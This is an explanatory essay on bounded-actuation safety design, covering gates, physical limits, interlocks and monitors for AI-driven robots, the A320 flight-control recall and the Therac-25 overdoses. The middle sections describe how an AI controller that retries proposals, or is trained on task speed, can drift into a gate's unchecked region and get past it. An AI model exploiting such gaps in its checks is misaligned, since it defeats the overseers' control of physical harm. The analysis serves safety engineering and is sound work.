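# Bounded actuation with a faulty gate: what physical limits and independent monitors still protect

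## What a bounded-actuation design is and what its gate does

Bounded actuation is a way of building a machine so that something outside its controller limits the effects the controller can cause. The *controller* is the complex part that proposes actions, such as an AI model, an autopilot or a person, and the designers do not trust it to be safe. A *gate* is a simpler component between the controller and the machinery that checks each proposed command and then passes, changes or blocks it. Commands that get through go to an *actuator*, which is anything that turns a command into an effect, such as a motor, a valve, a heater or the beam of a radiotherapy machine.

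A bounded-actuation design is appealing because it leaves much less to verify. Nobody can check a neural network with billions of parameters against every situation it may meet, but an engineer may well be able to check a few hundred lines of code that compare a speed with a limit. The machine's safety then depends on that code, which can still have bugs. A faulty gate can pass a command it was meant to block, and what happens next depends on the rest of the machine.

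### One command, from proposal to motion

As an example, suppose an AI model controls a robot arm that works at a bench beside people. The arm has an effective mass of 10 kg, which is the mass a person in its way would feel at the point of contact. The motors could drive it at 2 m/s, but the gate holds it to 0.25 m/s whenever someone is near. It can speed up or slow down by at most 5 m/s². These figures are illustrative. In a real arm, effective mass changes with the pose. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compares the constant value in the robot specification ISO/TS 15066 with an estimate that depends on pose and direction, and the permissible speed changes accordingly. The example uses a constant 10 kg to keep the arithmetic simple.

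To get a screwdriver, the AI now proposes to swing the hand across the bench at 1.5 m/s while a colleague is leaning over the bench.

The proposal starts as a row of numbers, and the same number can request different motions depending on whether it refers to the robot's base or to the tool, and on whether it gives a target or a change. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI-driven robots, gives the example of an arm at 0.10 m, for which a target of 0.12 m and a step of +0.02 m are the same request. A gate that confused a target with a step would check a motion that never happens, so it makes sense to put the gate after the software has converted the numbers into the form the robot uses. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes robot software that does this. It first converts coordinates, units and the order of the joints. A component named SafetyGuard then checks the result against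 limits on joints, workspace, speed, acceleration and duration, and can reject a command, replace it with a halt or trim it to a permitted value. On the bench, the gate receives a request for 1.5 m/s and a sensor reading that puts a person nearby, and it sends 0.25 m/s to the motors.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes such a gate as a function that takes the machine's state, *x*, and the controller's desired command, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and returns the actual command, *u*<sub>act</sub>. The actual command must keep the machine safe and stay as close to the desired command as safety allows.

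A gate's *envelope* is the set of commands or states it ought to permit, and a speed limit alone is not enough to define it. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it has not yet broken a rule, but it cannot brake in time. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the rule now from the smaller set of states in which the machine can keep satisfying it indefinitely, given what its actuators can do. For an arm moving at speed *v* that brakes at *a*, the two sets differ by the stopping distance, *v*²/2*a*. At 5 m/s², that is about 6 mm from 0.25 m/s and 40 cm from 2 m/s, counted from the moment braking starts. Even with perfect code, a gate will get the answer wrong if it has the wrong position for the colleague's hand.

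After passing the gate, the command reaches the motors, where *physical limits* apply. Hardware or physics sets these bounds, and they hold whatever the software commands. Even if a corrupted command specified 10 m/s, the arm would move no faster than 2 m/s. Designers can also choose such bounds. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (2017) presents a method for computing which states a system can reach when its control inputs are limited, and for tightening those limits until it can no longer reach the dangerous ones. In its example, a line of vehicles driving close together, the bounds rule out a crash, though the line may settle more slowly after a disturbance. The method works for any bound that holds, but a maximum speed in a settings file is a weaker bound than a motor's top speed because the next software fault may overwrite the setting.

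Two further kinds of protection work alongside this path. An *interlock* is a device that prevents or stops an action unless a required condition holds, whatever the AI requested. For example, a switch on a cage door can cut power to the motors while the door is open. A *monitor* watches the machine's behaviour separately from the gate and can trigger a stop or a fallback. On the arm, it might be a second speed sensor at the joint with its own small processor and its own line to the brakes. The gate checks requests before the arm moves, but the monitor measures the actual motion, so it may detect that the arm is moving at 1.5 m/s when the gate approved 0.25 m/s. PhyAgentOS has a similar watchdog that looks for components that have stopped responding, which checks on individual commands would not reveal. Beneath the watchdog, the robot's own joint limits, collision detection and emergency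 stop stay active when the software above them fails.

An interlock or a monitor needs a *safe state* to put the machine in, meaning a condition that the system can enter, and stay in, without causing harm. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) describes the usual way of making this state easy to reach, de-energise-to-trip, in which the protection works by removing power, so that a power cut or a broken wire also leads to the safe state. For the bench arm, the natural choice is to stand still with the brakes on. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stand still, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling pattern instead. Even for an arm, standing still can be unsafe, because an arm that brakes while pressing someone's hand against the bench keeps the hand clamped there. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) explains that the current robot standard, ISO 10218-2:2025,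 distinguishes this kind of clamping contact from a passing blow, after which the body part can recoil.

### Words for failure

The screwdriver command illustrates the terms safety engineers use for how such layers fail. The request for 1.5 m/s near a person is a *demand* on the gate, an occasion when a protective layer has to act. If the gate lets the request through, that is a *missed violation*. If it halts the arm when the bench is empty and the motion is harmless, that is a *false stop*. The chance that a layer fails on a randomly chosen demand is its *probability of failure on demand*, which is 0.001 for a gate that misses one violation in a thousand. Harmless requests do not count as demands, so this probability can remain unknown even after a gate has handled millions of them correctly.

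*Defence in depth* is the use of several protective layers, so that harm requires all of them to fail. The monitor is meant to catch what the gate misses, but if both rely on the same camera to tell whether a person is near, a smear on the lens makes both fail at once. This is a *common-cause failure*. *Diversity* means using layers built on different principles, sensors or code, or by different teams, so that they do not fail together. For example, a pressure mat on the floor can still detect a person when the camera lens is smeared. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after accounting for all the layers.

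### One idea under several names

The idea of bounded actuation has a long literature under other names, though the term itself is not standard. Hobbs and colleagues call it *run time assurance* and note that engineers in many fields have reinvented it independently, under names that include sandboxing, emergency braking and active safety. In their opening example, the untrusted controller is a human. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

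Roboticists who train learning systems tend to speak of a *safety filter*, which *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) defines as an automatic mechanism that monitors an autonomous system's state and modifies its intended actions when it detects a risk. Computer security has the *reference monitor*, which every request must pass through. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) draws a parallel between the two, in that a trusted component decides what to do with an untrusted component's proposals. The word "gate" is now common in work on robots run by language models. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) introduces SafeGate, which can accept, reject or defer a task given in ordinary language before the robot plans it.

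These names do not correspond exactly. Many runtime-assurance designs put the monitor, the switch and the backup controller in a single mechanism, which makes sense for guarding against a faulty controller. If the gate itself may be faulty, the monitor must be outside it to check it, because a fault that disables the gate may well disable a monitor inside it.

### Two recent proposals and the gates they assume

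*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for a worst-case controller, an AI of unlimited intelligence that knows all the source code and tries to cause a catastrophe. The gate is a "rule enforcement module", a deterministic program that runs on a separate computer and has sole access to the actuators. It compares each command with rules that human authorities have written and replaces a forbidden command with a permitted one, which may be to do nothing. Digital signatures and a security chip protect the module and the rules against tampering.

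The proposal states three assumptions: the AI and the system it controls run on physically separate devices, attacks come through software and networks rather than physical tampering, and people can write rules that, if fully enforced, prevent the harms that matter. Wang and colleagues list nine ways the scheme could fail. The proposal uses cryptography and trusted hardware to address seven of them, in which an AI bypasses the module, alters it or steals a key. The other two are defects in the module's code and gaps in the rules.

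The paper assumes that adequate rules exist and treats gaps in them as outside its scope. For defects in the code, it argues that the module is simple enough to verify as "bug-free". The module's decision logic has no memory or side effects, and its inputs are bounded, so testers can check every case and proof tools can cover every path.

The argument depends on an exhaustive check, which is believable for the bench arm's single rule. It is less believable for the module the paper describes, which also contains an interpreter that turns rules in near-natural language into formal ones. The paper recommends existing rule engines such as Drools for this module, and its case for them relies on years of industrial use, which is real evidence but not an exhaustive check.

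The formal proof does not show that the gate is correct either, because it assumes this from the start. One premise is that for every command *c*, rule set *r* and state *s*, the module returns the correct correction, rectify(*c*, *r*, *s*). Another is that some rule set makes every corrected command acceptable. The signature checks then establish that the module and rules in use are the ones people signed, and it follows that every command reaching the actuators is acceptable. But a signature shows that nobody has altered the program since its developers approved it, so a program they approved with a bug in it would still pass the check.

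None of the experiments planted a bug in the module. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plan routes on grid maps, and it succeeded in 90% of trials on 3×3 maps and 10% on 7×7 maps. When the module sent each illegal step back for another try, success rose to 100% on every map size. In other tests, they tampered with the module's file or tried to reach the actuator port from a different program, and the system rejected both.

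Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, point out that a robot can stay within every physical limit and still do something foolish, such as setting a soft toy on a hot stove, which a filter on speeds and forces would not detect. They propose two gates. A *decision gate* screens whole plans and can require a new plan or ask the user what was meant. An *action gate*, which they call the "last line of defense", checks low-level commands just before they reach the robot. A monitoring layer supplies both gates with estimates of risk. In their main example, a child walks in while a robot is carrying a hot pan. The monitoring layer defines a moving keep-out zone around the child, and the action gate enforces it with a clearance of 1.0 m, instead of the 0.3 m that would be enough if the only risk were a collision.

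Kim and colleagues base their assurance on a boundary of authority. Every proposal must pass through the gates, whichever model produced it, so no single model has to be right. This deals with a bad controller, but it doesn't ensure that the gate decides correctly. The action gate takes its constraints from the monitoring layer, so if that layer puts the child in the wrong corner of the kitchen, the gate will protect the wrong corner. It also uses the same techniques as existing action-level filters, which the paper criticises for needing predefined danger zones and accurate models of motion. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that guardrails built on AI models may share training data, and hence errors, with the models they check, and that a slow decision gate may produce its decision late. They support the proposal with argument and worked scenarios but report no experiments.

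Tests elsewhere mostly put the fault on the controller's side as well. The drone framework *SOTER* (2018) kept its aircraft safe despite bugs injected into the advanced controller. In *Physical Agentic AI* (2026), language models directed a crew of simulated robots. When nothing checked the individual commands, all eight injected faults got past the planning stage and six moved a robot. With a deterministic gate in place, none did. These results show that a working gate stops a bad controller. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) states that in the Simplex architecture, a classic form of runtime assurance, the guarantee holds only if the decision module and its backup controller execute correctly in every control cycle. A crash of the operating system beneath them is enough to void it.

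Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" A second gate to check the first would need a third. They report that proponents of the Simplex architecture use simple switching logic and backup actions planned in advance, which leave less to verify, while other approaches may rely on mathematical proof. Hobbs and colleagues also acknowledge that the mechanism can add components that can fail. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes a different design, not yet built, which adds a layer close to the actuators, below the AI and the rule-enforcing hardware. This layer clamps commands and limits thrust independently of everything above it.

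A designer who relies on the gate can promise that the bench arm never exceeds 0.25 m/s near a person. The promise that the arm never exceeds 2 m/s does not depend on the gate, and the promise that something will stop it in time depends on what the monitor and the gate have in common. If the gate is wrong, which parts of the safety claim still hold?

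## How a gate can be wrong, and how often the fault matters

What physical limits and independent monitors still protect depends on how the gate is wrong. A gate with one bad limit still checks every command, while a gate that has crashed checks none. Faults also differ in how often they matter. A gate that misses only fast swings to the left does no harm until the controller proposes one while somebody is in the way.

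### Six kinds of fault

The bench arm's gate should hold it to 0.25 m/s near people. Suppose the programmer forgot that velocities can be negative, and the code only checks whether the requested velocity is less than 0.25. The gate then blocks a swing to the right at 1.5 m/s but passes the same swing to the left, because −1.5 is less than 0.25. Units are just as easy to get wrong. If someone enters the limit as 250, meaning millimetres per second, but commands arrive in metres per second, the arm cannot move fast enough to exceed the limit.

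A gate can make a correct comparison too early. For example, it might approve a 0.8-second swing across an empty bench, only for a colleague to lean in after 0.2 seconds. Computer scientists call this a race between check and use, and *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) relates it to the gap between authorising an AI agent's action and carrying it out. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety layer for robot arms run by commercial AI models. During a long movement, its "commit gate" checks the scene again just before certain operations, such as opening the gripper or pouring. In one test task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket while the arm is lifting a dumbbell to put there. The second check shortens the gap, but the cat could still jump in between that check and the dumbbell's release.

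Data can be stale or corrupted. If the camera freezes, the gate may keep reading the last picture of an empty bench. Even a short delay matters, because in 0.3 seconds an arm moving at 2 m/s covers 60 cm, more than the 40 cm it needs to brake. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, recommends explicit limits on the age of data and on how long a command stays valid. Recent data can also be corrupted. In the usual 32-bit format for storing fractions, flipping a single bit turns 0.25 into 1.0, so one disturbance in memory could quadruple the arm's speed limit without any change to the code.

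A gate can only check the commands that reach it. A technician might write a calibration routine that sends commands straight to the motors, and leave the routine where the AI can call it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proves that no output from a language model can get a denied action past its "command gate", but the proof assumes that every action goes through the gate and that the programmers implemented the gate's decision function correctly.

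A gate crash is dangerous if the motors keep following the last command they received. Suppose the gate approves a speed of 2 m/s while the bench is empty and then crashes. The arm keeps moving at 2 m/s, and nothing slows it when someone walks up. If commands expired after 50 milliseconds, the motors would brake instead. Worse, some software would send the AI's raw commands to the motors whenever the gate is down. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, warns against this and makes the gate a mandatory part of the path to the actuators.

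Lastly, a program can correctly enforce the wrong rule. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six trained versions of robot-control models with a blank instruction. They completed a task anyway in 2.5% to 94.0% of episodes, depending on the version. In a simulation based on the recorded episodes, an interlock that blocks all movement when there is no command prevented every one of these unwanted starts. But any text in the instruction channel opens the interlock, whether or not somebody meant it as a command. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues point out that a robot arm's path can pass a collision check and still end with a phone in a bowl of water.

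Several of these faults arise where components interact. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) found 364 such bugs in software built on the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework, and analysed 121 of them closely. Configuration and synchronisation were among the problems. The study covers robot software in general, so it gives no fault rate for gates, but a gate in such a robot depends on the same connections between components.

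### False stops, and gates that fail closed

The examples so far are all missed violations, but the same mistakes can cause false stops. If the limit is 0.25 and commands arrive in millimetres per second, the gate blocks almost every movement.

A gate can score well on safety by stopping a robot needlessly. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, built a gate for simulated robot arms and scored it by how many rule violations it prevented. It cut violations by 98 to 100% on five tasks and by 34.9% on a sixth, but it reduced task success to zero on all six. The configured keep-out zone crossed the middle of the workspace, so the gate discarded the robot's whole action on 75 to 100% of steps. It still passed the acceptance test, which did not count completed tasks. A test of a gate therefore needs to include harmless commands as well as dangerous ones,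 particularly since a needless stop can itself cause an accident.

A gate that cannot reach a decision can *fail open*, letting commands through, or *fail closed*, blocking them. AuthGuard-R fails closed, rejecting commands when fields are missing, information about the robot's state is out of date, or the checking program has an error. This means the robot stops working whenever the gate, its clock or the network is unavailable. AuthGuard-R therefore allows a small set of emergency actions under a separate policy, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or returning to a marked safe position.

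Failing closed does not protect against the sign error, because the gate with that error still returns a decision on every command, without any exception or warning. Its decisions are wrong for fast swings to the left.

### Why a bug can wait for years

For a missed violation, the controller has to propose something unsafe and the gate has to let it through. If unsafe proposals arrive at a rate of *λ* per hour and the gate's probability of failure on demand is *p*, then

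rate of missed violations = *λ* × *p*.

Suppose the bench arm's AI makes one unsafe proposal every 100 hours and the gate misses one in 1,000 of them. On average, the gate would miss one every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. A single arm could easily be retired before anyone discovered the bug. In a factory with 1,000 such arms, a missed proposal would put someone in danger about every 100 hours. Other layers of protection can also keep a bug hidden, as hardware interlocks did in the Therac-20 radiotherapy machine.

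A gate that works most of the time also hides *λ*. If a new version of the AI makes ten times as many unsafe proposals, the arm's visible behaviour may hardly change, because the gate corrects nearly all of them. For this reason, *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving robots, recommends logging proposed actions separately from executed ones.

### The Airbus A320 recall

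A recent aviation incident shows how a fault in handling corrupted data can enter a mature safety-critical system. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The US investigators' preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), gives a height loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement after four or five seconds, according to the French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*.

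The suspected component was an elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which turns orders from the pilot or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. It sits where a gate would, though it computes movements as well as limiting them. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix. European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day, requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a repair site. In the United States, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need the work. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble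 to fix A320 flight controls issue* reported that the fix for newer aircraft was essentially to undo a recent software update, while older ones needed new hardware.

The worst case was much more serious than the incident. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), now in force in Europe, warns that an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. It still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

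Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains how a software update could make an aircraft vulnerable to radiation. A single high-energy particle can flip a bit in memory or in a processor. Aircraft designers defend against this mainly with redundant channels that outvote a faulty one, but software can also help. On the landing gear of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues kept three copies of every critical value, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. He guesses that the A320 update, L104, added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little of this protection. The American investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026.

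Daniels thinks bit flips are probably quite common at cruising altitude and that most aircraft systems tolerate them. If he is right, the case fits the product *λ* × *p*. The update would have raised *p* and left *λ* unchanged. Going back to the old software would have lowered *p* again, with no change in the radiation.

### A controller that tries again

The estimate *λ* × *p* is much less reliable for an AI controller than for particles from space that hit software, because the controller, unlike the particles, may respond to its gate.

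Even *λ* is hard to estimate. Zhu and colleagues gave six leading AI models control of robot arms in tasks designed to contain hazards. Without the safety layer, between 9.06% and 76.92% of runs ended in harm or potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. These rates do not show how often the same models would be dangerous in ordinary work. If the bench arm met one of these hazardous tasks an hour and its gate missed one unsafe proposal in 1,000, the expected time to a missed violation would be about 15 months with the safest model and under eight weeks with the least safe.

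The calculation counts one proposal per task, whereas AI planners often make several. In LEASH, the gate that reviews individual actions cannot end the task. When it rejects an action, the planner proposes a revised one, and the gate scores that in turn. If a gate misses each unsafe proposal with probability *p*, and a controller submits *k* unsafe variants whose outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

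1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 500, this is about 39%, so a gate that is right 99.9% of the time on single proposals would fail in about two out of five such searches. The failure rate can be lower, since a planner may respond to a rejection by proposing something safer, and LEASH reduced harm with all six models. Still, the error rate for one check is a poor guide to the risk of a whole task.

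Independence is a strong assumption, too. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the range of possibilities. For the 500 variants, the chance of at least one error ranges from 0.1%, if the gate's errors always occur together and retrying adds nothing, to 50%, if they never occur together. A designer can't tell from *p* alone where in this range a gate will fall.

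A deterministic bug is better described by the region of inputs it affects than by a miss rate. The gate with the sign error gives the same answer to the same command every time. If the AI submits an identical swing to the right 500 times, the gate blocks it every time, but the first fast swing to the left gets through. A measured miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would only mean that one test command in 1,000 happened to land in the faulty region.

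A search that varies the direction would soon find the region the gate misses, and training could push the AI toward it. Suppose the AI learns from how quickly it finishes its tasks. The gate slows swings to the right near people but not swings to the left, so the AI scores better when it goes left. After enough training, most of its unsafe proposals could be to the left, and the gate's miss probability on those demands would be close to 1. The AI would not need to know about the gate or intend to evade it.

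This also means that a test result can become invalid when the controller changes. For a robot updated over repeated rounds, Zhou and colleagues show that the chance of a violation in at least one round is at most the sum of the chances for each round. The rounds need not be independent, but each chance must be valid for the system as adapted so far, and estimates from an obsolete model do not meet that requirement.

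### What a gate must guarantee against any controller

Wan and colleagues also prove a theorem about what a gate must achieve when a controller can retry and select. They call an action viable if carrying it out keeps the machine within its safety rule and leaves its fallback available. The gate fails at a given step if it would permit even one action that is not viable, whether or not the controller proposes that action.

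According to the theorem, this failure probability equals the chance that the worst possible controller gets a non-viable proposal carried out. This is because the worst controller will choose a bad action whenever the permitted set contains one, and no controller can do so otherwise. The theorem allows for controllers that know the true state of the machine and can see the permitted set, so it also covers any amount of retrying.

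For a run of *T* steps, the paper then derives a bound on the chance of breaking the safety rule at any point:

P(violation) ≤ *ᾱ*<sub>1</sub> + *ᾱ*<sub>2</sub> + … + *ᾱ*<sub>*T*</sub> + *η*.

Each *ᾱ* is an upper limit on the chance that the permitted set is faulty at that step, and it must hold for every controller and every history. The *η* is the chance that the design-time safety argument is wrong, meaning the argument that viable actions and the fallback keep the machine safe. In practice, the controller must also have no other route to the actuators, and nothing it reports about itself may loosen the check. A rule that waived the check whenever the controller reported high confidence would violate this last requirement, because a controller could always report high confidence. The sets must also meet a technical condition, which holds automatically when the number of possible actions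 is finite.

If the conditions hold, engineers can retrain or replace the AI without redoing the safety argument. But the sum can grow quickly. With 100 checks a second and a limit of one in a billion on each, the bound rises by 0.00036 per hour, or about 1 in 2,800. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend deterministic checks that allow for every state the machine might be in, given the sensor readings. Such checks, if built correctly, add nothing to the bound, and the remaining risk comes from estimating the state and from *η*.

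On the bench arm, the sign error puts "left at 1.5 m/s" in the permitted set whenever a person is nearby. Wherever that swing would be dangerous, the gate's failure probability in the theorem's sense is 1, even if random tests gave a miss rate of 1 in 1,000. This is a worst case, and an ordinary controller may never propose the swing. Wan and colleagues also note that a non-viable action is not guaranteed to be safe but will not necessarily cause harm. Still, a designer who wants a guarantee that holds for any controller has to eliminate the faulty region, because making it smaller does not help.

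### What a proof of the gate covers

This is a good reason to work on proving the gate correct instead of adding more layers. Tests check only a sample of the possible commands, while a proof covers all of them, so no untested code remains for a search to find. Extra layers add code, hardware and false stops, and each may have its own faulty regions.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes how simplicity can support a claim that a system has no design faults. It discusses Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was correct, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and Littlewood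 and Rushby think its engineers might have been able to claim that it had no design faults. They call such a system "possibly perfect". A perfect gate would have a miss probability of zero on every demand, so it would not matter how the AI chose its proposals.

A formal proof shows that code meets a specification. For the bench arm, the specification might limit the output speed to 0.25 m/s in either direction whenever the person signal is on. The gate with the sign error does not meet this specification, so an attempted proof would fail and expose the bug, but the other faults are harder to rule out.

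| Fault on the bench arm | Would a proof of the gate's code exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Sign error in the comparison | Yes, if the specification limits speed in both directions |
| Limit in mm/s, commands in m/s | Only if the specification fixes the units on both sides |
| Colleague leans in after the check | Only if the specification covers changes during the movement |
| Frozen camera or flipped bit | No, though a proof can cover code that detects some of these faults |
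| Calibration routine that skips the gate | No, because the routine is outside the gate |
| Crash with the last command in force | In part: the gate's own code may be free of crashes, but the operating system may not be |
| Phone lowered into water at a permitted speed | No, because the code meets its specification |

The specification is a common weak point. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish a correct program, which meets its detailed requirements, from a perfect one, which never fails in a way that matters for safety, because detailed requirements are often wrong. One of their examples is a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, caused by a poor algorithm for filtering out false spikes in sensor readings. If a specification had prescribed that algorithm, a proof could have confirmed that the software followed it. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat a formal proof as one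 piece of evidence for perfection, alongside confidence in the specification and a record of failure-free tests. They still assign a probability to the system being imperfect.

Sensors impose a limit that no improvement to the code can remove. If the bench arm's camera reports an empty bench on one in 1,000 of the occasions when someone is there, the gate's miss probability stays at about 0.001 even after a proof has removed every bug. Wan and colleagues consider two situations that require different decisions, such as an empty bench and a bench with a person at it. Let *β* be the chance that the gate blocks a fast swing at the empty bench, and *ᾱ* the chance that its permitted set is faulty when the person is there. Let *δ* measure how well the sensor data distinguish the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. They prove that

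*ᾱ* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

If a smeared lens makes the two situations look identical, *δ* is 0. A gate that allows the fast swing 90% of the time when the bench is empty must then also allow it at least 90% of the time when someone is there. The designers can avoid this by having the arm move slowly in both cases, or by adding a sensor that can tell them apart.

Proofs usually also depend on assumptions about hardware and timing. A proof about source code normally assumes that memory keeps the values the program wrote there, and a bit flip breaks that assumption. A proof that the gate gives the right answer does not show that it gives the answer in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends analysing the whole path from sensor to actuator, including the slowest responses and missed deadlines, because the worst delays can be harmful even when the average looks harmless.

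## The same software bug with and without hardware interlocks: Therac-20 and Therac-25

In the 1980s, the Therac-20 and Therac-25 radiotherapy machines contained the same timing bug. It blew fuses on the Therac-20 but caused fatal overdoses for two patients in Tyler, Texas, on the Therac-25, which lacked many of the older machine's hardware interlocks. This comparison is probably the closest thing to an experiment on how far independent hardware protects people from faulty software. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files.

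### Two beams from one machine

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 are linear accelerators that treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. For tumours near the surface, the machine aims electrons straight at the patient. For deeper tumours, it fires the electrons into a target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped filter called a flattener evens out the X-ray beam but also greatly weakens it, so the machine has to start with far more electrons. Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book on system safety, puts the electron current for X-rays at about 100 times the current for electron treatment.

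On the Therac-25, a turntable moves the equipment for each beam into place. The electron position holds magnets that sweep the beam from side to side, spreading it to a safe concentration. The X-ray position holds the target and the flattener. In the "field-light" position, a mirror and ordinary light show where the beam will fall, and the accelerator should be off.

A high current with the turntable in the electron position sends a narrow, intense electron beam into the patient. The same current is normal with the target and flattener in place, and the electron position is normal at a low current. A gate that checked the current and the turntable position separately would therefore approve both.

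A typical single treatment is about 200 rad (an older unit of absorbed radiation), and 1,000 rad over the whole body can kill. The Therac-25 gave some patients more than 10,000 rad, though over a small area.

### Software in place of interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company, CGR, made the Therac-20 by adding a minicomputer, for convenience, to an older CGR machine that could work without one. The machine kept its mechanical interlocks, and separate circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam.

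AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and, as Leveson and Turner report, decided not to duplicate all of these protections. The software positioned the turntable, read its position from three small switches and controlled whether the beam could turn on, so one program was both controller and gate. Some hardware protection remained, including a system for cutting power after a hardware malfunction, but no independent device checked that the turntable matched the beam.

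A single programmer wrote the Therac-25 software over several years. Its tasks ran concurrently and communicated through shared memory, with no reliable way to stop one task from changing a value while another was using it. AECL also reused Therac-20 routines for electron treatment. The company's quality assurance manager apparently did not know this until the same bug turned up in both machines.

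### The eight-second race at Tyler

The operator at the Tyler clinic typed quickly from long practice. On 21 March 1986, she entered "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip, and went back to correct it. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the fault from AECL's description of the code:

1. The operator entered "x" and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The keyboard routine stored the mode and energy in a two-byte variable and marked the prescription as complete.
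2. The data-entry routine read one byte of the variable, looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. A delay routine ran several times during those eight seconds and was meant to look for corrections. It looked only while a certain flag was on, and it cleared the flag at the end of its first run.
4. The operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were over. By then, the delay routine was no longer checking for changes.
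5. Another routine read the other byte, which now held the electron setting, and put the turntable in the electron position.
6. The data-entry routine finished, found the prescription marked as complete and moved on. The screen showed an electron treatment and "beam ready", but the beam settings were still those for X-rays.

The software apparently had no check that could detect the mismatch. When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". The overdose had saturated the ion chambers that measure the dose, so the display showed only 6 units of radiation delivered out of 202 requested. The software classed the stop as a minor "pause", which the operator could clear with one key. She was used to such pauses and pressed the key, and the beam hit the patient again as he was getting up from the table.

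AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Therac-25 and could not reproduce the fault. The clinic put the machine back into use on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction with another patient. The hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, which required editing quickly. An AECL engineer who tried the next day failed until Hager explained this.

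### The skipped check at Yakima

The bug behind an overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 was in the part of the software that acted as a gate. Before a treatment, a set-up routine ran repeatedly, often several hundred times, while it waited for the machine to be ready. On each pass it added one to a counter called Class3. If the counter was not zero, a second routine checked the turntable's position and blocked the beam if the position was wrong. If the counter was zero, the software skipped the check.

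The counter was one byte long, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. According to Leveson and Turner, the operator pressed the "set" button just as it rolled over, while the turntable was still in the field-light position. The software then turned on the full 25 MeV beam with no target in place and no scanning.

AECL repaired the error by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every pass. A proof or a careful review might have found the error, but ordinary testing could easily miss it. A tester who pressed the button 100 times at random moments would have had about a two-in-three chance of never pressing it while Class3 was zero, even if the failure required no other condition.

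### Six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s. Leveson and Turner describe six overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and the software fault is known for only three of them.

| Date and clinic | Estimated dose | Result | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 rad | Patient lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 rad | Severe hip injury; patient died of cancer that November | Unknown, possibly the counter |
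| December 1985, Yakima | No figure; much less than in 1987 | Patient recovered with minor disability after surgery | Unknown |
| March 1986, Tyler | 16,500–25,000 rad | Patient died after five months | Data-entry race |
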